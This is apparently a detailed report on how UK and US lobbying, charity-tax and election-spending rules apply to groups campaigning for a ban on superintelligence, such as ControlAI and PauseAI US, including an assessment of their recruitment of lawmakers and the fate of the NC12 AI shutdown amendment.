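|---|---|
| A group's employee briefs a backbench MP or peer | None |
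| The same employee meets a UK minister | The department's published list of ministerial meetings |
| The same employee meets a minister's special adviser | Normally none |
| A hired consultancy emails a UK minister for the group | Register of consultant lobbyists |
| An employee of a group with 12 staff briefs an MSP by video | Scottish lobbying register |
| The same employee briefs the MSP by phone | None |

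Reformers have tried to close these gaps for years. In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister, recommended that consultant lobbyists also register their contacts with special advisers and with senior officials below permanent secretary, and give the date and subject of each contact. It wanted departments to publish ministers' meetings monthly and in one place. The Chartered Institute of Public Relations, a professional body whose members include lobbyists, has gone further by calling for in-house lobbyists to register. According to lgonza, the register for the last quarter of 2025 still left out in-house teams. It is unclear whether Andy Burnham's government intends to change this.

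### Parliamentary groups and members' interests

A campaign group can also work through an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), an informal group of MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest. Outside organisations often pay for the secretariat, which arranges meetings, finds speakers and drafts reports. After a series of scandals about who was paying, the House of Commons adopted tighter rules, which took full effect at the end of March 2024. An APPG now needs at least 20 members and can have at most four officers, and an MP can be an officer of at most six groups. It must register money or services worth more than £1,500 a year from any one source and publish accounts if the total exceeds £12,500. Foreign governments may not provide or fund a secretariat.

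Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, has run secretariats for all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) for 40 years and counts more than 375 parliamentarians across its groups, according to lgonza. Joining an APPG does not commit a member to any policy, so an advocacy group that wants politicians to state a public position on superintelligence has to ask them separately.

An MP must register any gift, hospitality or other benefit worth more than £300 from a UK source within 28 days, and must declare any relevant interest when speaking or tabling an amendment. If a campaign group paid £900 for an MP to attend an AI safety conference in Paris, the MP would register the trip and declare it when speaking in a later debate on AI. An MP may not take payment for lobbying other members or ministers.

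These duties cover benefits and formal roles, so they reveal only some of a campaign group's influence. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, the Labour MP Graeme Downie declared in a debate on 16 June 2026 that he was parliamentary chair of the Campaign for Secure Technology, and thanked it for preparing his amendments and speech. Alex Sobel, another Labour MP, spoke in the same debate for an amendment on which ControlAI had advised. He declared only a degree in information systems, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Advice on drafting is not ordinarily a registrable benefit, so Sobel had no evident reason to declare it. But a reader of the debate would not learn of ControlAI's involvement, which the group discloses on its website.

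### ControlAI's method and its results

ControlAI calls its approach the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff write to lawmakers they have never met and offer a briefing. At the briefing they explain extinction risk and ask the lawmaker to sign a statement, which ControlAI publishes with the lawmaker's name. Lawmakers who want to do more can speak in a debate, table an amendment or introduce a bill, and ControlAI helps with the text.

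The short statement notes that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a priority. It says that specialised AI brings benefits but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it asks the UK to introduce the binding regulation that the country has promised.

ControlAI started contacting UK parliamentarians in late 2024. It had the support of more than 110 legislators by early 2026 and 125 by 5 May 2026. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. By that date, the House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, and a Commons committee had approved a debate on advanced AI in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber.

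lgonza puts the number of meetings at more than 160 and the conversion rate at about 48.5%. The rate leaves out politicians who already supported the campaign and those who signed without a meeting or before it began. If all 160 meetings had been with different, uncommitted lawmakers, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures. At least 47 of the 125 must then have come some other way, most of them presumably in reply to ControlAI's own emails, since messages from its UK subscribers account for only five to ten. A donor deciding whether to pay for more briefing staff would want to know how those 47 signed, because an email costs far less than a meeting.

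The conversion rate is also a poor guide to how lawmakers who never replied would respond. Those who accept a meeting about extinction from AI are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation, so ControlAI could find it harder to recruit more lawmakers later, even with more staff.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

Members of Torchbearer Community compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns, and lgonza concludes that it was "at or near the top" for speed, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign. ControlAI staff helped to found Torchbearer, supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The study discloses these ties and invites criticism, but it ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money.

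The study's choice of eight well-known and relatively successful campaigns is a strength, because it made the test harder for ControlAI than a random sample would have. But most of the campaigns' figures measure something different from ControlAI's. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up councillors, Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of MPs who organised themselves. Results UK and the Conservative Environment Network counted members of broad groups.

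Only three campaigns asked parliamentarians to sign up to a specific demand. Zero Hour wants a Climate and Nature Bill, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted a climate change law. The table uses the study's figures for these three. For ControlAI, it counts only signatories at Westminster, because the other campaigns did not recruit in devolved legislatures. This is slightly unfair to ControlAI, whose staff spent some of their time in those legislatures.

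| Campaign | Signatories | Period | Signatories a year | Signatories a year per parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 | 16 months | 70 | 23 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6 to 12 |

On these figures, ControlAI was third of the four for speed and in the middle for efficiency. The People's Pledge and Big Ask figures count only MPs. ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year, the same as Zero Hour, but Zero Hour's figure is an average over five and a half years, and campaigns usually find their easiest supporters early.

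The comparison with the councillors' pledge has a similar problem. According to lgonza, ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians and the pledge reached 6.8% of all councillors. But 125 signatories are 8.9% of about 1,400 people, roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster alone. Without the 32 signatories from outside Westminster, ControlAI's share falls to about 6.6%.

The study's best argument for ControlAI is that its issue was new. Zero Hour began after Parliament had adopted a net zero target, and 61% of the public supported a referendum before the People's Pledge started. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Reaching 93 names at Westminster from that starting point, with three staff, is impressive. But a new issue can also be easier to campaign on, because legislators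 have no party line to defy and there are few organised opponents.

How much the signatories committed themselves to is also debatable. The study rates ControlAI's request as "high" and the People's Pledge's as "moderate". Yet a Labour MP who signs ControlAI's statement is asking a Labour government to keep its own promise, whereas the 81 Conservative MPs who voted for an EU referendum in October 2011 defied their party's instructions.

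The number of parliamentarians who sign up to a campaign is a weak guide to whether a law will follow. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act 2008, but it also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs. Zero Hour has more than twice as many parliamentary supporters as ControlAI had at Westminster in May, but its bill has not become law. Campaigns can also lose supporters at an election. The Conservative Environment Network's caucus fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 in 2024. ControlAI is less exposed to one party's defeat because its supporters come from several parties.

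### What became of amendment NC12

ControlAI first tried to turn support into law with new clause 12 (NC12), which Sobel tabled on 18 March 2026 as an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It had eleven co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The clause, published by UK Parliament as *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency.

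An emergency would have required reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important network or information system, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. The Secretary of State would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown, and operators could have applied to the High Court for relief. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The clause would also have required a government report every six months on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of "superintelligent AI".

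For a group worried about extinction, NC12 had a serious gap, because it covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. It would not have covered a developer's most powerful model while that model was still in training or used only by the developer's own staff, however dangerous it was. British ministers also could not have used the clause to shut down a data centre in Texas. NC12 was a modest safety measure, but it put the word "superintelligent" into a proposed British law, which may have mattered more to ControlAI than the measure itself.

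MPs debated the clause on 16 June. Sobel said he would not push it to a vote and asked the minister to consider adding it to the Bill. Two other Labour MPs, Melanie Ward and Luke Myer, backed the clause. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that the Bill already let the Secretary of State direct regulated organisations when a compromised system threatened national security, and that this could include ordering an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. He agreed to meet Sobel and Ward, according to Hansard.

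Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the House rejected all three of the other amendments it voted on that day. The Bill then left the Commons without NC12. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed a similar power in the Lords. Nothing suggests that peers adopted it.

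### From regulation to a ban

The demand became much more ambitious on 8 September 2026, when Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

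This letter is better evidence of ControlAI's influence than the 125 signatures, since people who signed the earlier statement might have wanted only safety tests. The letter, four months later, explicitly asked for a ban, and it had about three-quarters as many signatories as ControlAI had supporters in Westminster in May. It is not known how many people signed both documents, but the fact that so many signed the second suggests that at least some of the support was more than politeness.

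The government said the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. The outcome is unconfirmed, but Ten Minute Rule bills compete with many others for debating time on a few Fridays a year, and if MPs have no time to debate one, a single objection can stop it. These bills very rarely become law without the government's help.

Ministers are therefore the people ControlAI most needs to persuade but has met least. Using departments' published lists and the register of consultant lobbyists, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and industry from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The technology department alone accounted for 314, or about five a week, and its ministers heard from nearly nine industry participants for every one from outside industry. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind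 had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry organisations combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments, though it also briefed the prime minister's office. Twelve AI organisations had hired outside lobbyists, with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon using three firms each.

These figures show a large difference in access to ministers. The true difference is probably larger, because nobody publishes companies' contacts with special advisers or their informal conversations with ministers. The gap in the rules that leaves much of this activity undisclosed also means that ControlAI does not have to register its briefings. The figures do not show that industry persuaded ministers not to regulate. Many of the meetings may have been about investment, data centres or the use of AI in hospitals, and lgonza accepts that meeting companies is part of a minister's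 job.

On 30 November Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It*, 2026). ControlAI has been telling politicians much the same for two years, but so have many scientists and some AI companies. The prime minister's warning does not commit the government to Sobel's bill.

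## Lobbying Congress and state legislatures in the US

In Britain, ControlAI's briefings of backbench MPs do not have to appear on any public register. If the group does the same work in Washington, federal law can require it to register, name its lobbyists and report its costs every quarter. The tax code also limits how much a charity may lobby. The registration law and the tax code define lobbying differently, so a meeting with a senator about a treaty to ban superintelligence can count as lobbying under one but not the other.

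### What a 501(c)(4) may do

A 501(c)(4) organization that exists to reduce extinction risk could spend its whole budget lobbying for a bill against superintelligence. The requirement that it primarily promote social welfare would limit it only if it also campaigned in elections.

A 501(c)(4) also faces some lesser restrictions. If it lobbies, it cannot receive federal grants or loans, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), so founders who hope for a government research grant need to put the research in a separate charity. Businesses cannot deduct the share of their dues that a 501(c)(4) spends on lobbying and politics, so a group with paying members may have to either tell them what that share is or pay a tax on it. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), this duty does not apply if more than 90% of the dues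 come from members who each paid $143 or less in 2025, so a grassroots group with a $25 membership would be exempt.

### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The IRS has never set a threshold for "substantial", according to *Lobbying* (2026), a guide for charities by the law firm Venable. It weighs all the circumstances, including the time that paid staff and volunteers spend on lobbying. Elias Law Group reads the cases as treating 5% as generally safe and 16% to 20% as substantial, which leaves the range between 5% and 16% uncertain.

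Congress was concerned about this test and created an alternative, the 501(h) election, in 1976, according to a Treasury decision published by Tax Notes. A charity that makes the election has to keep its lobbying spending within a fixed scale, which the IRS sets out in *Measuring lobbying activity*.

| Yearly spending on the charity's purposes | Limit on lobbying spending |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% |
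| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount above $1.5 million |
| Above $17 million | $1 million |

Grassroots lobbying may take up at most a quarter of the limit. A charity that spends $2 million a year can spend $250,000 on lobbying ($225,000 plus 5% of $500,000), including at most $62,500 on grassroots lobbying. It may spend the full $250,000 on direct lobbying if it does no grassroots lobbying.

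The scale lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying. The limit is 20% for a charity with a $500,000 budget, 12.5% at $2 million and 1% at $100 million. Congress has never adjusted the $1 million cap for inflation.

A charity makes the election by filing Form 5768 at any point in the tax year. The election covers that whole year and continues until the charity revokes it. A revocation takes effect the following tax year. Churches and private foundations cannot make the election.

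The election particularly helps groups with many volunteers. The scale limits only spending, so it does not restrict lobbying that costs the charity nothing, such as some unreimbursed volunteer work. The default test counts those volunteer hours against the charity.

### What does not count towards the limit

For a charity that has made the election, a message counts as lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation. This includes proposals that nobody has yet introduced, so lobbying on them counts towards the limit. A message to the public usually counts only if it also encourages people to act, for example by giving a legislator's phone number or supplying a petition.

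The IRS's instructions also exclude several kinds of communication that would otherwise look like lobbying:

- Nonpartisan analysis, study or research. It may argue for a conclusion, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own.
- Technical advice, including testimony, that a legislature or committee has requested in writing. An informal invitation from one friendly member is not enough.
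- Communications about a decision that could affect the charity's own existence, powers or tax status.
- Messages to the charity's own members about legislation that directly interests them, as long as the charity does not urge them to lobby.

A group could therefore publish a report concluding that Congress should prohibit superintelligence, and send it to every congressional office, without using any of its lobbying allowance. To qualify, the report would have to deal properly with the evidence against its conclusion.

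Treasury regulations treat a treaty as legislation only once the president's representative begins negotiating it. Until then, a charity that has made the election can urge senators to support the idea of a pause treaty without using its lobbying allowance. Asking them to vote for a resolution calling for that treaty still counts as lobbying, because a resolution is legislation.

### What happens to a charity that lobbies too much

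If the $2 million charity spends $330,000 on lobbying, including $50,000 on grassroots lobbying, it is $80,000 over its overall limit and owes a tax of 25% of the excess, or $20,000. If it instead spends $200,000, half of it on grassroots lobbying, it is within the overall limit but $37,500 over the grassroots limit, and it owes $9,375.

The charity does not lose its exemption in either case. It loses the exemption only if its average lobbying spending over four years exceeds 150% of either limit. If its budget stays at $2 million, it would have to spend an average of more than $375,000 a year on all lobbying, or more than $93,750 a year on grassroots lobbying.

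A charity that has not made the election can lose its exemption after one year of excessive lobbying, and all its income then becomes taxable. A charity that loses its exemption this way also owes a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying spending. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing it would probably lead to the loss of the exemption, can owe another 5% between them. If the charity had spent $330,000 on lobbying, each of these 5% taxes would be $16,500. That is less than the $20,000 in the first example, but the loss of tax-deductible gifts would probably cost the charity far more. The charity also could not become a 501(c)(4).

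### PauseAI US

PauseAI US is a charity, but lobbying is one of its three main programmes, alongside media work and more than 50 local groups in 25 states. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, wrote on Manifund that the group is legally separate from the global PauseAI body partly because it lobbies and has to follow American rules closely. At the time, one of its three full-time employees was a dedicated lobbyist.

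In 2024 it reported $249,000 in expenses on its Form 990, according to Lucido Data, a database of non-profit finances. If all of that counted as spending on its charitable purposes, the 501(h) scale would have allowed it to spend up to $49,800 on lobbying, including up to $12,450 on grassroots lobbying.

A budget that PauseAI US published the same year came to about $295,000 a year, mostly salaries, which would raise the overall lobbying limit to about $59,000. If each of the three employees cost the same, including a share of the overheads, the lobbyist could spend about 60% of his time on lobbying before using up the whole allowance.

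The grassroots limit is tighter still. On its fundraising page, *PauseAI US*, the group asks for $10,000 for two years of software that would let supporters call their representatives from its website and would record the calls. If the group used the software only for campaigns on specific legislation, the $5,000 a year would take up 40% of the $12,450 limit. When it wrote the appeal, it had prompted just over a thousand calls, and 500 of them were clearly about legislation because they opposed a federal move to override state AI laws. Calls in favour of a treaty would not count towards the limit, because nobody is negotiating one.

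Its 194 meetings with lawmakers may have used little of the allowance, if volunteers held most of them at their own expense. The cost of preparing volunteers to lobby on a particular bill and the cost of the lobbyist's own meetings about it would still count.

Whether PauseAI US made the 501(h) election is unconfirmed. Schedule C of its Form 990 would show this, because charities that have made the election complete Part II-A and others complete Part II-B. PauseAI US would have taken a considerable risk by not making the election. With a third of its paid staff assigned to lobbying, and many volunteers as well, it could easily exceed the 5% that lawyers consider safe under the default test.

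Even with the election, the IRS could treat PauseAI US as an "action organization" if it concluded that only legislation could achieve the group's main objective. On its tax return, the group describes its purpose as encouraging Americans to help bring about a global pause "through education of all stakeholders", including people who work in the industry. Because companies could in principle pause voluntarily, this is a reasonable basis for charitable status. But on its fundraising page the group calls for an international treaty, and an IRS examiner might give that more weight.

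### Who has to register in Washington

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to both charities and 501(c)(4)s. An organisation with its own lobbying staff must register if it employs at least one "lobbyist" and expects its lobbying to cost more than $16,000 in a quarter. That threshold took effect on 1 January 2025, and the next adjustment for inflation is due in 2029, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025). An outside lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter.

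A lobbyist is someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for the employer or client on lobbying over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a conversation, letter or email to a "covered official" about federal legislation, regulation or policy. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff and senior or politically appointed people in the executive branch. Research and planning done to support these contacts also count towards the 20%.

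The organisation must register within 45 days of hiring someone to lobby or of that person's second lobbying contact, whichever comes first. Groups that act for a foreign government may instead come under the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

An organisation has to register only if it meets both the staffing and the spending conditions. If ten policy staff each spent 15% of their time on lobbying, at a total cost of $60,000 a quarter, none of them would be a lobbyist and the group would not have to register. Volunteers are never lobbyists under the Act, so PauseAI US could send hundreds of them to Congress without registering. However, on the budget above, its paid lobbyist alone would take the group past $16,000 in a quarter if he spent about two-thirds of his time on contacts and preparation. It is unconfirmed whether the group has registered.

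### Four acts under the different definitions

Suppose a group employs a registered lobbyist and supports a bill to prohibit superintelligence. The table classifies four things it might do.

| Act | Charity with the 501(h) election | Charity without it | Federal registration law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lobbyist briefs a senator's aide on extinction risk and names no legislation | Not lobbying | Usually not lobbying | A lobbying contact if it seeks to influence federal policy |
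| The lobbyist asks the senator to back the bill | Direct lobbying | Lobbying | A lobbying contact |
| A tool on the group's website helps constituents email senators in favour of the bill | Grassroots lobbying | Lobbying | Not a lobbying contact |
| The group holds a public rally | Grassroots lobbying if speakers urge people to press legislators for the bill | Lobbying if the rally supports the bill | Not a lobbying contact |

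A briefing for a senator's office is the hardest activity to classify. If the lobbyist explains the danger and then asks the office to support an international ban, the briefing is a lobbying contact under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, because the ban would be federal policy. For a charity that has made the 501(h) election, tax law does not treat the same briefing as lobbying unless the lobbyist also supports a specific legislative proposal. Even a purely factual briefing can count towards the Act's threshold of 20% of a lobbyist's time if it prepares for a later request.

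The cost of the email tool counts towards a charity's grassroots limit if the suggested message asks senators to vote for the bill. It does not count if the message asks them only to take extinction risk seriously, because such a message refers to no specific legislation.

A charity that has not made the 501(h) election must describe any rally meant to influence legislation in its tax return, even if the rally cost nothing. A charity that has made the election can hold a rally in support of a bill without using any of its lobbying allowance, as long as no one tells the crowd, in speeches or leaflets, to contact legislators or identifies the legislators who will vote on the bill.

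### What the quarterly reports show

A registered organisation files a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report lists the issues and bills the organisation lobbied on, the chambers and agencies it contacted, the lobbyists who worked on each issue and its total lobbying costs, rounded to the nearest $10,000. When the organisation first lists a lobbyist, it must also disclose any post that person held as a covered official in the previous 20 years. Twice a year, the organisation and each lobbyist separately report political contributions of $200 or more and certify that they have not knowingly broken Congress's rules on gifts and travel.

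*Lobbying Report* (2026), signed by Jeffrey H. Starr on 15 July for an organisation with an address in Dover, Delaware, lists "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" among its subjects. It names seven lobbyists who had all previously worked in Congress, two of them as members. The bills it lists cover subjects such as chip exports, protection for AI whistleblowers and the reporting of AI incidents, and none mentions superintelligence in its title. The organisation also lobbied for federal funding for research on controlling AI. The filing suggests that, although the group was worried about superintelligence, it was working mainly on narrower measures.

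Reports filed under the Act do not show which members of Congress the lobbyists met, or whether the lobbyists supported each bill. Reports that use the Act's own definitions also leave out grassroots and state lobbying. They would not include the cost of placing the $16 million of advertising that ControlAI hopes to buy, even if every advertisement told viewers to call their senators. A charity can choose to report its costs under the tax definitions instead, and its total then includes grassroots and state lobbying. Two groups' totals are therefore comparable only if both groups used the same method.

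The congressional offices that publish the reports can ask for corrections but cannot enforce the law. If a group does not respond within 60 days, they refer it to the federal prosecutor in Washington. Knowingly breaking the law can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and doing so knowingly and corruptly can bring up to five years in prison.

### ControlAI and the CAIS Action Fund

ControlAI's US organisation is a 501(c)(4), so tax law does not limit its briefings. Miotti and colleagues report that, with about one staff member, it briefed 18 members of Congress in person and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. Anyone who gave such briefings full-time to build support for an international ban would very probably be a lobbyist under the Act. ControlAI would pass the Act's spending threshold if it spent more than $64,000 a year on that person.

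It is unconfirmed whether ControlAI has registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. If it registers, it may have to name the British company that has given it money, because the Act requires registrants to disclose foreign bodies that finance a substantial part of their activities. House guidance generally treats 20% as substantial.

ControlAI's $50 million plan would pay for about 18 people, who it expects could meet every member of Congress within three to six months. This seems optimistic given its own figures. One employee has met 3.6 members a month, and at that rate 18 people would need about eight months to meet all 535, even if the remaining members were as willing to meet as those already met. At the rate ControlAI has briefed offices, the team could brief every office in under two months. The timeline is therefore realistic for meetings with aides, but Miotti and colleagues acknowledge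 that they do not know how often members would attend.

The CAIS Action Fund's website describes its approach as convening, collaborating and educating, and does not mention lobbying, but the group registered under the Act in September 2023 as an organisation with its own lobbyists. A group can both educate congressional aides and lobby them, but a donor who read only the website might not realise that this one lobbies. Its quarterly spending is unconfirmed.

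### Encode and the Secure AI Project in the states

Congress has passed no major AI safety law, but several states have, and some groups now concentrate on state legislatures. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project, a non-profit led by a former Open Philanthropy employee, were both lobbying in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee in early 2026. All three states have Republican-controlled legislatures.

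In Nebraska the two groups hired the same law firm within days of each other in early January. By mid-March they had spent nearly $50,000 between them, not counting staff time. They were promoting the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which a Republican introduced on 15 January. The bill would require companies that operate chatbots to publish safety plans and set up a formal system for reducing risks.

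They supported similar bills in Utah and Tennessee. In Utah, Encode commissioned a poll that found broad support for the bill, then cited the poll in mass text messages urging voters to press their representatives, a form of grassroots lobbying. Encode also gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, days before he introduced the bill, which a charity could not have done. In Tennessee, the two groups run a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, although they are based in Washington and San Francisco.

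The Washington Examiner treats the order of events as a sign that the groups were behind the bills. That inference is weaker than it looks, because all three legislatures begin their sessions in January, when lobbying contracts and new bills would appear together anyway. The Secure AI Project says that elected officials often approach it first. But a group that hires lobbyists a few days before a bill appears has probably already seen a draft, and lobbying records cannot show who suggested the bill. The gift to Fiefia is harder to defend because, even if it had no influence on the bill, its timing gave opponents an easy criticism to make.

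ControlAI wants to work at the state level, as these groups already do. Its $50 million plan includes about six people to work with legislators in a few priority states.

### How state registration differs

Lobbying a state legislature does not count towards the federal registration thresholds, because each state has its own rules. It does count towards a charity's 501(h) limit.

Nebraska requires anyone who lobbies on an organisation's behalf, paid or unpaid, to register with the Clerk of the Legislature before starting, and it has no equivalent of the federal 20% test. A volunteer whom PauseAI US authorised to lobby for a bill in the state capital might have to register, although the same person would not in Washington. A constituent who speaks only for herself does not have to register. After each session, Nebraska's lobbyists must also list the bills they worked on and the position they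 took on them, while federal reports do not give positions.

In California, an employee becomes a lobbyist by spending at least a third of their paid time in a calendar month communicating directly with state officials to influence their decisions. An outside contractor becomes one by earning $2,000 in a month for such communication. Research does not count towards the one-third test, so a policy analyst who spent the month writing briefings and attended two meetings with officials would not be a lobbyist in California, but might be one under federal law.

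California compensates for this by requiring organisations to disclose more of their costs. According to State and Federal Communications' *Ask the Experts* (2014), those that employ lobbyists must report part of the pay of other staff who lobby. An organisation with no lobbyist must report once it spends $5,000 in a quarter on influencing state decisions, including by urging the public to contact legislators. If Encode had sent its Utah text messages to Californians about a bill in Sacramento, it would have had to include their cost in a public report. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definitions, it could send the same messages about a bill in Congress without reporting the cost.

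## Campaigning around UK elections

A British group can ask MPs to support a ban on superintelligence without registering, but election law may apply if it asks voters to elect people who support the ban. The Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, which Parliament amended in 2014 and 2022, limits how much non-party campaigners may spend before a general election and requires the bigger spenders to register with the Electoral Commission, the elections regulator.

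### When issue campaigning comes under the Act

Spending counts only if the activity takes place in the regulated period, can reasonably be seen as intended to influence how people vote, and reaches the public.

For a general election, the regulated period is the 365 days ending on polling day. The prime minister usually announces the date only weeks ahead, so most of the period has passed before anyone can be sure it has begun. For the election of 4 July 2024, it began on 6 July 2023, according to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?*

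The second condition, known as the purpose test, is the hardest to apply. The Electoral Commission's *Non-party campaigner* (2023), a statutory code that gives campaigners a defence if they follow it, lists four factors: whether there is a call to action, the tone, the context and timing, and how a reasonable person would see the activity. An activity can meet the test without naming a party, because promoting "candidates who support a particular policy" is enough. Having another purpose does not exempt an activity, so a group that urges people to vote for candidates who oppose superintelligence cannot avoid the rules by showing that it also wanted to teach voters about extinction risk.

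The rules would cover a poster that reads "Vote for candidates who will ban superintelligence", but probably not one that reads "Superintelligence could kill everyone", even in the week of an election, especially if the group had displayed it for months. The second poster could become riskier if only one party promised a ban, because under the code, praise for a policy closely associated with a party counts as a sign of electoral intent. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, so this is not yet a serious problem for it.

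The activities that can count are publishing material, canvassing or market research, media events, transport to gain publicity, and public rallies. Material sent only to members or to people who signed up for it does not count, and neither does the time of unpaid volunteers. If 200 PauseAI UK volunteers delivered leaflets asking people to vote for a ban, the group would count the printing and any travel it paid for, but not the volunteers' time.

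### Thresholds, limits and reports

According to the explanatory notes to the Transparency of Lobbying, Non-party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014, the 2014 amendments raised the registration threshold in England from £10,000 to £20,000. The Elections Act 2022 added a lower, UK-wide threshold of £10,000. The thresholds below were in force in February 2026, and the national limits date from 1 January 2024.

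| Spending in the regulated period | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Up to £700 | Open to anyone, including bodies based abroad |
| Above £700 | Open only to eligible campaigners, mostly people and bodies based in the UK |
| Above £10,000 across the UK | The group must notify the Commission first and goes on its register |
| Above £20,000 in England, or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland | The group must also report its spending and donations |
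| £17,553.25 in one constituency | Maximum |
| £586,548.60 in England, £81,571.40 in Scotland, £54,566.40 in Wales, £39,443.60 in Northern Ireland | Maximum in each nation |

The constituency limit is 0.05% of what a party contesting every seat may spend. Erskine May's *Election campaigns*, part of the standard guide to parliamentary practice, gives the party limit as £54,010 per constituency, or about £35.1 million for 650 seats. That makes the constituency limit £17,553.25. Bond's *Campaigning under electoral law*, a guide from the network of British aid organisations, gives it as £17,533.25, apparently by mistake. A lower national limit applies to a campaign for one particular party, unless the party authorises more in writing.

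A registered organisation must appoint a "responsible person", who is legally answerable for its compliance. It must also check any donation of more than £500 given specifically for regulated activity. The donor must be on the Act's list of permissible sources, which are based in the UK, and cannot be a political party. The organisation has 30 days to return a donation from anyone else. It does not have to make these checks on money given for its general work, such as £20,000 from a donor who does not mention the election.

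Groups above the reporting threshold file a spending return within three months of the end of the regulated period. Those that spend more than £250,000 have six months, but must include an auditor's report. Between the dissolution of Parliament and polling day, groups above the reporting threshold also file weekly reports of large donations, which the 2023 code defines as those above £7,500. Quarterly donation reports start once a Parliament is four years old, which the present one will be in July 2028.

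If two groups plan a campaign together and both intend to spend money on it, each must count the whole cost. If ControlAI spent £8,000 and PauseAI UK £6,000 on joint advertisements, for example, each would count £14,000 and both would have to register. Alternatively, ControlAI could register as the "lead campaigner" and report all the joint spending, and PauseAI UK would not have to register if its other regulated spending stayed small. Groups do not become joint campaigners just by signing a joint letter, lending a logo or campaigning on the same subject.

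It is unconfirmed whether the Commission's public register lists any group campaigning on AI extinction risk. A group's absence would not suggest wrongdoing, since most of these groups' UK activities would not meet the purpose test.

### Spending for or against one candidate

Section 75 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 sets a separate and much lower limit on what a group can spend promoting or criticising a particular candidate in a constituency or ward. In English local elections, the limit was £50 plus 0.5p for each elector in the ward, according to a spending form from the Electoral Commission (2023). In a ward with 8,000 electors, that is £90. For a parliamentary candidate, the limit was £700 at the 2024 general election, but it is unconfirmed whether this has changed since. A group can exceed the limit only if the candidate's agent authorises the spending, which then counts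 towards the candidate's own limit.

A group could therefore spend thousands of pounds in a constituency asking people to vote for "a candidate who will ban superintelligence", but only hundreds asking them to vote for Jane Smith because she supports a ban. If Smith were the only local candidate who did, the first message might identify her clearly enough for the lower limit to apply to it too.

### Charities and campaign companies

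A non-charitable company may endorse candidates, and it does not have to notify the Electoral Commission if its regulated spending stays below £10,000. A charity may never endorse anyone, whatever it spends and even if it registers with the Electoral Commission.

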